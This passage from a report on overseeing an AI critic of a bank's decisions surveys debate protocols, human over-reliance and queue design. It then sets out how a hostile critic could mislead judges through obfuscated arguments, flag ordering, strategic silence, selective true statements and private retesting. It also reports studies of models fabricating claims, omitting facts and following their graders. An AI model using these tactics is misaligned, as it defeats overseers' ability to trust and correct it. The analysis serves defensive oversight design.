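A defender from another developer would be less likely to share a hidden aim with the critic, although models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. The bank would also have to manage a second untrusted model.

Other remedies use fewer resources. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of up to 150 words kept their critic from dominating, but a critic may need more room to explain a subtle fault. The bank could also make the judge reach its own verdict before it reads the flag, so that it has something to compare the criticism with. This requires an extra run for each flag and works only if the judge can do the task. When Elasky and colleagues' weakest judges did try to check a claim, they made elementary arithmetic errors.

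Using more judges may not help much. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven models with several voting and discussion methods, and none significantly improved the group's accuracy. When similar models discussed a case, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, so a bank that used a panel should choose models that differ from each other.

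### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even a defender as strong as the critic can fail against an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that nobody can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor.

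A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of the ten claims is false. But identifying it requires finding a factor, and no known method can do this in a reasonable time for a large enough number. In the simplest form of debate, the opponent must choose one range to challenge. The dishonest debater then splits that range into ten smaller ones. After three rounds, an opponent who is guessing has one chance in a thousand of having chosen the false claim every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing them.

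A hostile critic could use the same method against a correct decision. It might give forty reasons to believe that a customer is secretly controlled by a sanctioned company, with one false link that neither the defender nor the judge can find.

One solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument beforehand, in enough detail for the judge to check any step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proved that an honest debater can then win with a modest amount of computation, even if its opponent can use exponentially more. This is the only result here designed for a defender with far less computing power than its opponent. A string-matching program could easily record every comparison it made, but the record would prove only that the program had followed its rules, not that two similar names belong to different people.

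### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require the full argument. A *prover* supports a claim, and an *estimator* only has to say how likely each part of it is. At the bank, the critic would be the prover, since it is the one claiming that a decision is wrong, and the defender would be the estimator. After the estimator has given a probability for the main claim, each round goes as follows:

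1. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into smaller claims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The prover gains if these show that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction it named, and loses if they point the other way.
5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round.

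In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover also starts with a reward that depends on how much the estimator agrees with its main claim.

In the example of the prime number, the estimator can assign each of the ten ranges a 10 percent chance of containing the factor. The prover hasn't located the factor either, so whichever range it chooses, the estimate will probably be wrong by only 10 percentage points. After another split, the error is about 1 point, so the prover earns almost nothing. In ordinary debate the sceptic has to find the flaw in the argument, but here the prover has to find a flaw in the sceptic's probabilities and loses if it can't.

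An honest prover can also win, but only under two assumptions. The first, *provability*, is that the strong model can correctly assess every smaller claim in its argument. The second, *stability*, is that the conclusion isn't too sensitive to changes in any of the smaller claims. Formally, if each smaller claim changes with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion must change with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* measures how fragile the argument is.

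Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has a *ρ* of 10, because a one-in-ten chance of error in each step could make the conclusion certainly false. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, this is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the chain. The estimator's probabilities must be accurate enough for such small rewards to be detectable.

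The protocol rejects fragile arguments even when they are true, so the bank would lose some correct flags, such as one that traces a company's ownership through a long series of documents. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept such losses because the protection against false arguments doesn't depend on stability. In 2026 they corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of their main theorem.

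There are three obstacles to using this at the bank. First, the proof assumes that the estimator can repeatedly call on the prover's own abilities, so a small trusted model couldn't be the estimator by itself, and the bank would again need a second copy of the strong model or something equally capable. Second, the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of pieces in each split. This factor is 64 for two pieces and about a billion for ten. Third, the protection holds on average over many cases, so a critic that was honest about nearly all payments might still win a false argument about a few it selected.

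### How success changes as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had language models play four games and gave each model Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 10 games in 11. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers.

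They then estimated how often a trusted model could successfully oversee a model rated 400 points higher in general ability, using a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, where that helped. The estimated success rates were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding backdoors hidden in code and 9.4 percent for stopping an AI's escape in a simulated war game. All four rates fell as the gap grew.

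The estimate for debate, 51.7 percent, is far better than those for the other games, but a judge would be right 50 percent of the time by guessing, so the judge got almost nothing from the debate. The estimates are also rough, because they extend straight lines fitted to older models that were told to play dishonest roles. Stronger judges reached better verdicts on the main set of questions. The strength of the debaters made little difference because they were equally matched, so that finding doesn't apply to a strong critic facing a weak defender.

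The bank needs a critic that is somewhat stronger than the judge, because otherwise the critic's arguments would add nothing. But the wider the gap, the less able the judge is to catch a critic that misleads it. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that the bank should make the judge as strong as it can. When they replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with the same model as the critic, the judge's score when it saw only the answer rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while its score in debate hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837. The better judge did just as well with a helpful critic and depended on it much less. The bank can't use a judge as strong as the critic, because that judge would be just as hard to vet, but it can use the strongest model it has good reason to trust.

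## Settling disagreements with people as judges

The bank could have its staff, rather than a model, judge the flags. They may accept false flags or run out of time before they have looked at every flag. These problems are connected because most ways of making people more careful also make them slower.

### When people follow a wrong verdict

*Over-reliance* means following an AI when one would have done better without it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, measured this in people checking facts. Trained raters labeled each of 1,918 sentences written by the chatbot Gemini accurate or inaccurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict with a confidence score. It judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for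 people recruited online.

The main experiments used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It got only 60.5 percent of these right, and people working alone did better. Ten separate groups took part, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, along with warnings that it could be misleading. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in five of the groups.

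| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | About 45 |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9 | No clear change | No clear change |

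The 45 percent is calculated from the other figures in its row. People who saw the reasoning and verdict tended to follow them, which helped when the verdict was right. On sentences where the verdict was wrong, they did much worse than people working alone. A verdict shown with only a confidence score also made people significantly worse on those sentences, while a verdict by itself had no statistically clear effect.

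Quotations alone did not cause this harm, probably because they left people to reach their own conclusions. The pages the fact-checker found may also have been useful even when it misread them. A program had checked that every quotation was genuine, but genuine quotations can still mislead.

Showing people two opposing arguments didn't cause over-reliance either, because they couldn't simply follow an AI that argued for both answers. But it also didn't help them when the AI's verdict was right. This display had twice as much text as the next longest, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored it. The fact-checker also hadn't been trained to argue for both sides.

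On these figures, showing the AI's reasoning and verdict beats showing quotations alone only if the AI is right at least 74 percent of the time. The bank's well-meaning critic is right in 29 percent of its flags, and a hostile critic might never be right. The bank should therefore show only the quotations, whatever it believes about the critic's motives.

Bonuses and practice didn't solve the problem. Some groups could earn a bonus equal to an hour's pay for being right at least 80 percent of the time, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse when the verdict was wrong. In a later round, people had more experience and scored 74.1 percent on the 280 sentences without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output with a confidence score lowered it to 70.0 percent. The bank's reviewers would do this work every day, so the later round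 may better predict their performance.

Asking several people about the same sentence helped more than any of the displays. In a follow-up with quotations, individuals were right 75.1 percent of the time and the majority 84.5 percent. Carro and colleagues found no such gain with panels of model judges. However, having five people review each of the critic's 278 daily flags would take about 230 hours of work a day.

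### Why more research may not help

People may miss a wrong flag even when they have time to look into it, because of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what they already believe. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in people who knew that an AI was usually right but sometimes wrong.

In the first experiment, 192 people each got four two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They first answered on their own and were right 55 percent of the time, little better than guessing. After discussing each question with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, they were right 71 percent of the time. Accepting all of the model's original answers would have made them right 75 percent of the time.

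Half of these people also read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion. They moved less towards its preferred answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better. These results and Google DeepMind's suggest that showing people both sides protects them when the AI is wrong but doesn't make them better judges in general.

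Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer by asking in different ways, or both. The researchers point out that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was good at deception.

The second experiment allowed much more research. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question, they gave an initial opinion, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time. The research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Offering some of them $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this.

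Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, but the list didn't help. They were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the others. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions were likely to be useful. A separate group of ten people who saw nothing from the AI also scored 73 percent. That group is too small for a precise comparison, but two of its members did better than all 106 freelancers.

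Recchia and colleagues think people may have become more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they confirmed any part of its argument. The same could easily happen at the bank. Suppose a flag identifies a customer as a sanctioned person based on the customer's birthplace and a former employer. A reviewer who confirms both details may become more confident in the flag, though neither shows that the customer is the person on the sanctions list.

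### An AI that speaks second

One way to limit the AI's influence is to have people decide before they hear from it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe a large example in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German breast screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram. For 260,739 women, at least one of the radiologists used software from Vara, a company that also took part in the research.

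The software has a "safety net" that alerts a radiologist who judges a mammogram unsuspicious when the AI classifies it as highly suspicious. The alert marks the area of concern, and the radiologist accepts or rejects it. If the radiologist accepts it, several radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests.

The AI considered 3,959 mammograms suspicious enough for an alert. It showed the alert in 2,233 of these cases, because the radiologist had already seen a problem in the others. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, or 48 percent. Group discussion then stopped about half of the accepted alerts from leading to a recall. The remaining 541 led to recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every eleven alerts shown.

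After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while the recall rate was about the same. One extra cancer per 1,000 women amounts to about 260 in the group with AI, which suggests that most of the 204 cancers were additional discoveries, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. The estimate of one extra cancer per 1,000 is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 1.7.

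PRAIM cannot show how much of the benefit came from delaying the AI's alerts until after the radiologists had read the mammograms, because no group saw the alerts first. The radiologists also knew something about the AI's assessment in advance, because the software labelled 59 percent of the mammograms in the AI group "normal" before anyone read them, and a missing label was a mild warning.

The researchers also did not assign mammograms to the two groups at random. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some made that choice after seeing whether the AI had labelled a mammogram "normal". Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, and several checks supported their result, but a randomised trial would be stronger evidence.

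The study also can't yet show whether radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Some of those women may have had cancer, and finding out will take two to three years of follow-up. The benefit of the accepted alerts is somewhat uncertain, because 61 of the 204 cancers were an early form that doesn't always become dangerous.

### When there are too many flags

The alerts in PRAIM were rare but took time. The 110 radiologists who used the software each saw about one a month over 20 months. They spent a median of 99 seconds on mammograms in the safety net, compared with 30 seconds on those the AI left unclassified. A bank reviewer might face dozens of flags a day, and could well become less careful or fall behind.

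A much larger backlog has built up in software security. In Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and its partners use Claude models to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws found in open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a critical review of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By November 2, the models had produced 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in the ledger.

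| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

These figures make the project look less productive than it was. Anthropic also counts flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to the report, which brings the total to 629, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, ends its review by advertising its own products.

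The backlog grew even by Anthropic's count. By May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes, according to figures quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By November 2, the totals were 5,087 and 629, according to Anthropic (2026). The number of reported flaws without a known fix had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these were probably waiting to be fixed rather than judged, so the figures don't measure how long it takes to judge a report.

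Judging the findings has been slow too. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, is to have people review reports before sending them, and to send them at a pace that maintainers can manage. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that even at this pace, some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

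Anthropic then let maintainers choose to receive reports that no person had reviewed. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) presents this as a fast track for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The reports arrive sooner, but the maintainers have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 weren't security flaws and six were real but minor, according to Poireault. The other nine were still awaiting a decision.

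Anthropic gives a true-positive rate of 94.2 percent for its findings. According to KIberblick, this rate covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, and it counts duplicates as valid. The rate is therefore weak evidence of the quality of reports that nobody has checked, which may explain why it seems hard to reconcile with curl's experience.

Delay also makes findings less useful. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck shows that duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in the two months to November and attributes this to other people finding the same flaws first. Payment flags would go out of date much faster, because once the bank has released a payment,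 even a correct flag may be too late to stop it.

### Which flags to review first

Suppose the bank has enough staff to review only the first 100 of the critic's 278 daily flags, and lets the program's decision stand on the rest. The bank then in effect rejects the other 178 flags, including any that are correct, because of their place in the queue.

If the bank reviews flags in the order they arrive, the critic controls which ones people see. This order works very well when a well-meaning critic first reports the flags it is most confident in. As in the earlier example, 60 of the first 100 would be correct and the bank would end the day with 50 errors. If the same critic reported 100 false flags first, reviewers would correct nothing and create about 10 new errors, for a total of 110. A hostile critic could choose that order deliberately. Limiting the critic to 100 flags a day doesn't fix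 this, because the critic still chooses which 100 cases people see.

The bank could instead review the most serious cases first. Someone other than the critic should decide how serious they are. Among Glasswing findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that high. If the bank's critic rated its 278 flags as Claude did, 254 would be critical or high, and the ranking would hardly help the bank choose which to review first.

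A better measure would be one the trusted program can read directly, such as the size of the payment. If the 100 largest flagged payments contained 80 percent of the money at stake, reviewers could cover most of the possible loss with about a third of the work. But the flags on large payments aren't necessarily the correct ones, and reviewers might never check errors in small payments. The curl project has separated its queue by severity since October, accepting reports of low and medium severity only as public issues.

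A third option is to pick 100 flags at random. On average, 29 would be correct, and the bank would end the day with about 81 errors. This is much worse than following a well-meaning critic's order, but a critic could no longer affect the result by changing the order. The bank could also use the random sample to estimate what share of all the flags are correct. If 29 of the 100 prove correct, probably between 22 and 36 percent of all 278 are. The other two methods can't provide this estimate, because the flags that people review may be unusually good or bad.

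A sensible compromise would be to spend most of the reviewers' time on the largest payments and the rest on a random sample. If the reviewers believed all of the critic's false flags, the critic would still cause 100 new errors a day, whatever order they checked the payments in.

### Designing the review

The bank has to decide whether reviewers should form an opinion before they see the flag. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which doing so reduced over-reliance. PRAIM also used a version of this step successfully, but Recchia and colleagues' participants gave an opinion first and still became more confident in wrong answers. One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists have the expertise to judge a scan themselves, while most people can only guess about Lojban grammar. As with a model judge, forming an opinion first probably helps only reviewers who can do the task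 unaided.

A first reading also adds more work at the bank than in a hospital, because radiologists read every mammogram anyway, while no person has looked at most of the bank's payments. If a first reading added five minutes to each review, 278 flags would take another 23 hours a day. The bank could require it only for payments where a wrong reversal would be especially harmful.

Hiding the flag at first doesn't fully hide the critic's opinion, because reviewers know why a payment is in their queue. Recchia and colleagues warn that people who can guess what an AI thinks may lean towards its view before they start checking. The bank could mix in payments that the critic hasn't flagged, so that being in the queue no longer means the critic objects. Adding 100 of these a day would take reviewers about 17 more hours, at ten minutes each.

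When reviewers do see the flag, it should probably contain evidence rather than a conclusion. For a possible match with a sanctions list, the bank could show the payment record beside the list entry, without the critic's argument or confidence score, and ask whether both describe the same person. If a flag makes no sense without the critic's argument, the bank could show that argument alongside the case for the program's decision, though this means more reading and may not improve accuracy overall.

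Finally, the bank could require reviewers to write a reason for each verdict. The evidence that this makes people more accurate is weak. Recchia and colleagues required written reasoning from their second batch of freelancers, who still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. The researchers changed the payments and instructions at the same time, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

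Written reasons would still let a supervisor see whether a reviewer had checked the evidence or merely repeated the flag. At a minute each, writing reasons for all 278 flags would take under five hours a day. The bank should require reasons for accepting a flag as well as for rejecting one. If reviewers had to explain only their rejections, accepting would be quicker, and reviewers with a long queue would have an incentive to accept flags they doubted.

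## Steering through true criticisms, silence and emphasis

Even reviewers who never made a mistake would see only the cases the critic flagged. A critic can influence the bank by selecting which cases to flag, without making any false claims.

Suppose the bank also has a trusted program that decides loan applications. It has refused 1,000 people in each of two towns, Ashby and Benton, and 50 of the refusals in each town were wrong. The critic finds all 100 mistakes but flags only the 50 in Ashby. The adjudicator checks the 50 flags and correctly upholds them all. The bank's errors fall from 100 to 50, and the critic has done no harm as measured by the earlier bound on false flags, because it has created no new errors. But the bank has corrected only its mistakes in Ashby, even though those in Benton were identical.

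If the bank can lend to everyone who qualifies, this is still an improvement, since 50 people get loans they deserve and nobody in Benton is worse off. But if it has a fixed sum to lend, the 50 extra loans in Ashby replace 50 others, some of which would have gone to Benton. The bank may also conclude that its program works well in Benton and stop looking for mistakes there.

A critic can produce a milder version of this effect by reporting every mistake but varying the emphasis. Suppose it flags all 100 mistakes, but labels those in Ashby "clear errors" and those in Benton "possible inconsistencies". If reviewers uphold 90 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, the bank corrects 45 mistakes in Ashby and 30 in Benton.

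### How much the critic can choose

A critic that knows of 20 faults and reports five can choose the five in 15,504 ways, which is about 14 bits, or 14 yes-or-no decisions. If the order of the reports also affects what reviewers do, there are 1,860,480 possibilities, or about 21 bits.

A flag cap reduces this freedom. With no cap, the critic could report any combination of the 20 faults, which gives it 20 bits before counting the order. But a cap also gives the critic an excuse for omissions, because even an honest critic limited to five faults has to leave out 15.

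The number of bits measures the critic's freedom, not the harm it can do. If all 20 faults are equally serious, every choice of five is worth the same to the bank as a whole. But if five of the faults cost the bank $10,000 each and the other 15 cost $100 each, an honest critic would report the five expensive ones and save the bank $50,000. A hostile critic could report five of the $100 faults and save it $500, and both critics' flags would all be true.

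### When silence gives a fault away

Economists have studied how much a person can gain by telling only part of the truth. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of information about a product but can't lie about any of them, perhaps because the buyer can test the claims. Milgrom proved that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters. He credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

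Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a course at Stanford, explains the reasoning with students' grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 show theirs to employers. Employers will assume that the others average 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by showing their grades. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, so those between 2.45 and 2.9 also show theirs. This continues until only a student with the lowest possible average has nothing to gain from showing it.

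If this worked at the bank, the critic couldn't protect the mistakes in Benton, because the bank would ask it to show that each refusal there was right and would treat any refusal it failed to defend as wrong.

The argument depends on three conditions that don't hold here. The bank would have to know that the critic had worked out the right answer in every case. The critic would need a way to prove that a refusal was right, but here it only reports faults. And the bank would have to know what the critic wanted, as Milgrom's buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell more. If the bank didn't know whether the critic favoured Ashby, Benton or neither, it wouldn't know which omissions to distrust.

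Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A flag cap puts the adjudicator in much the same position as the buyer. The adjudicator can guess that the critic chose the flags that best suited its own aims, but still doesn't know what the other faults are.

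### When silence has an innocent explanation

In Milgrom's main result, the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested studying what happens when the buyer can't check this, but did not do so. Dye (1985) took up a similar problem in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asking why managers are reluctant to release information about their firms.

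In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, a manager sometimes has no information and can't prove that. Investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager has bad news or no news. They assume something in between, so managers with bad news do better by keeping quiet.

In the grades example, suppose some students have no transcript, for reasons unrelated to their grades. Smith's formula then gives the grade below which students who have a transcript will hide it.

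| Students without a transcript | Grade below which others stay silent | Share of students with a transcript who hide it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody gains from silence | 0% |
| 10% | 2.48 | 24% |
| 50% | 2.83 | 41% |
| 90% | 2.97 | 49% |

A few students who honestly don't know are therefore enough to let many others stay silent on purpose. When only one student in ten has a good excuse, almost a quarter of the others can pretend to have the same one.

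The adjudicator faces the same uncertainty, because even the best AI reviewers miss many real faults. If a critic doesn't mention a wrong refusal in Benton, the adjudicator can't tell whether it kept quiet deliberately or failed to notice the error. A more capable critic should miss fewer faults, so its silence would be more suspicious, but the bank would need to know how capable it was.

Silence about a whole group is easier to notice than silence about one case. If the bank had reason to expect similar numbers of mistakes in the two towns, 50 flags in Ashby and none in Benton would look very strange. A careful critic would avoid notice by flagging 50 in Ashby and 35 in Benton.

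### Winning over a judge who knows the method

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009; journal version 2011) showed that selective reporting can work even on a perfectly rational judge who knows exactly what the other side is doing.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge would acquit everyone without evidence, and would convict only the guilty 30 percent after a perfect investigation. The prosecutor can choose a less than perfect investigation but must report its result honestly. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of innocent ones.

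Out of 100 defendants, this investigation implicates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each implicated defendant has an even chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows that half of them are innocent but can't do better with the evidence available.

A critic could do something similar with true statements. Suppose it reviews 1,000 borderline loan refusals, of which 300 are wrong, and finds that the program used an out-of-date address in all 300 wrong refusals and in 300 of the 700 correct ones. It flags all 600 and truthfully reports the old address each time. The adjudicator knows that half of these refusals are wrong but can't tell which, so it may as well reverse them all. If it does, the bank corrects 300 errors and makes 300 new ones, so the number of errors stays the same, but the critic has got 600 people loans.

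Half of those flags are false flags because they were raised against correct decisions, but every statement in them is true. A program that checks only whether the address was out of date would pass all of them.

The bank can protect itself by demanding more certainty. If the adjudicator reverses a refusal only when it is at least 75 percent likely to be wrong, the critic can flag no more than 100 correct refusals alongside the 300 wrong ones. The bank's errors then fall from 300 to 100, but the adjudicator will also reject some true flags that have weaker evidence.

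The prosecutor's success depends on the strong assumption that the prosecutor chooses the investigation in advance, the judge knows what it is, and the prosecutor reports the result whatever it shows. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out that a language model normally gives its advice after seeing the case and can't bind itself to a reporting rule that outsiders can verify. If the critic could choose its remarks freely after seeing each file, the adjudicator would have no reason to believe that an old address meant an even chance of error.

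Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, reproduced classic results of this theory with language models writing recommendation letters and arguing court cases. They note that when two sides deal with each other for a long time, each learns the other's strategy, which has much the same effect as a binding promise. A bank that tracks the critic's accuracy creates this kind of relationship. If the bank trusts any critic whose flags are right at least half the time, the critic can raise one false flag of its choice for each true one and still be trusted.

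A critic may also run tests in private and choose which results to report. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender who runs one test in public, may run more in private, and then shows only some of the private results. Selective reporting matters most when the trusted system is a small language model whose answers vary. If the model gets a question wrong 5 percent of the time, a critic that asks it 20 times has a 64 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, which it can report without mentioning the successes. The bank can prevent this by repeating the test itself and counting both failures and successes.

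### Models trained to persuade

Language models already choose among true statements to create an impression. *Trilemma* (2026) studied how AI agents act when being honest, keeping a secret and finishing a task conflict. One model had to explain why it was taking on a task, but without revealing a colleague's private concern. It reasoned, "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts." Its motive was considerate, but a hostile critic could use the same skill.

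Training can strengthen this skill. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models try to persuade another model of a claim taken from real debates. Stronger models shifted the other model's position more and adapted what they revealed as the conversation went on. Rewarding a small model for successful persuasion made it about as persuasive as much larger ones.

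*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) looked at what else such training teaches. The study used records of criminal trials from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. Over three rounds, it tried to convince a larger model, acting as juror, that the defendant was guilty. Its reward was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for using the right format. The instructions told the model to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty.

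The training made the models much more persuasive. When the juror started 10 percent sure of guilt, the untrained models raised this to about 59 and 47 percent on average, and the trained ones raised it to 96 percent. But the trained models also invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. They also invented more in two settings they had not trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

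Some of these inventions were probably not deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true, models with more training were worse at recognising the inventions. So a critic could give false reasons for its flags without any plan to deceive.

Wei and colleagues did not measure how often the prosecutor left out evidence that helped the defendant. They instructed it to reveal evidence strategically and classed framing as a legitimate method. Their results show that rewarding persuasion increases fabrication, but not how it affects selective reporting. The models were also small, and the same model played the juror and identified the fabrications.

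When Wei and colleagues penalised dishonest methods, the models' use of them fell by 55 to 57 percent, and the models became persuasive more slowly. The penalty worked better against pressure, such as telling the juror what to believe, than against distorting the facts. Models trained to recognise their own fabrications became almost perfect at it but used forbidden methods about as often as before.

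Penalties for false claims may also encourage omission. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had one model describe a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to a second model, which could check a few of the facts. In one comparison, the first model lied and exaggerated much more when the second could check nothing. When the second could see the truth about anything the first mentioned, the first largely stopped lying and instead left out unfavourable facts.

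The second model still judged most accurately when it could verify everything mentioned, but models seemed poor at interpreting omissions. In the versions with 24 facts, three of the five models tested as judges assumed that the missing facts were about average, whereas Smith's employers would have rated them lower. The models' assumption was partly reasonable, because the other side was charged for each claim and might have left facts out to save money.

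True statements can also mislead when someone arranges them to suggest a connection. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that 12 of 14 models accepted unsupported claims more than 65 percent of the time after seeing only truthful material. The rate stayed above 50 percent after a majority vote or a review by another model.

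### What the critic's training rewards

An organisation that rewards its critic for each upheld flag is rewarding persuasion, much as Wei and colleagues did. The critic learns to report whatever the adjudicator will accept, which only partly overlaps with the real faults.

Suppose the critic finds 80 real faults, 40 obvious and 40 subtle. The adjudicator upholds 95 percent of flags on the obvious faults but only 40 percent of flags on the subtle ones. If the critic gains one point for an upheld flag and loses one for a rejected flag, it gains 0.9 points on average by reporting an obvious fault and loses 0.2 by reporting a subtle one. It will learn not to report the 40 subtle faults, even though it has no hostile aim.

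If the bank removes the penalty, the critic gains on average by raising any flag that might be upheld, including false ones. A smaller penalty of 0.3 points works better in this example. Flagging a subtle fault then earns 0.22 points on average, while a false flag that the adjudicator upholds 10 percent of the time loses 0.17. But a false flag that the adjudicator always upholds still earns the full point, however large the penalty for rejected flags.

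*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence that models learn to follow their graders. What developers want usually also earns a high score, so it is hard to tell which of the two a model is following. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing tasks. The researchers then gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

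The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The wider gap suggests that the later version adjusted its behavior much more to what the grader appeared to reward.

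None of these models was acting as a critic, and safety training might have reduced the effect. Still, the result is a reason to expect a critic trained on an adjudicator's verdicts to learn that adjudicator's preferences. If reviewers tend to reject complaints about the bank's most profitable rules, the critic may stop making those complaints. The bank would then see fewer complaints and might conclude that the rules had improved.

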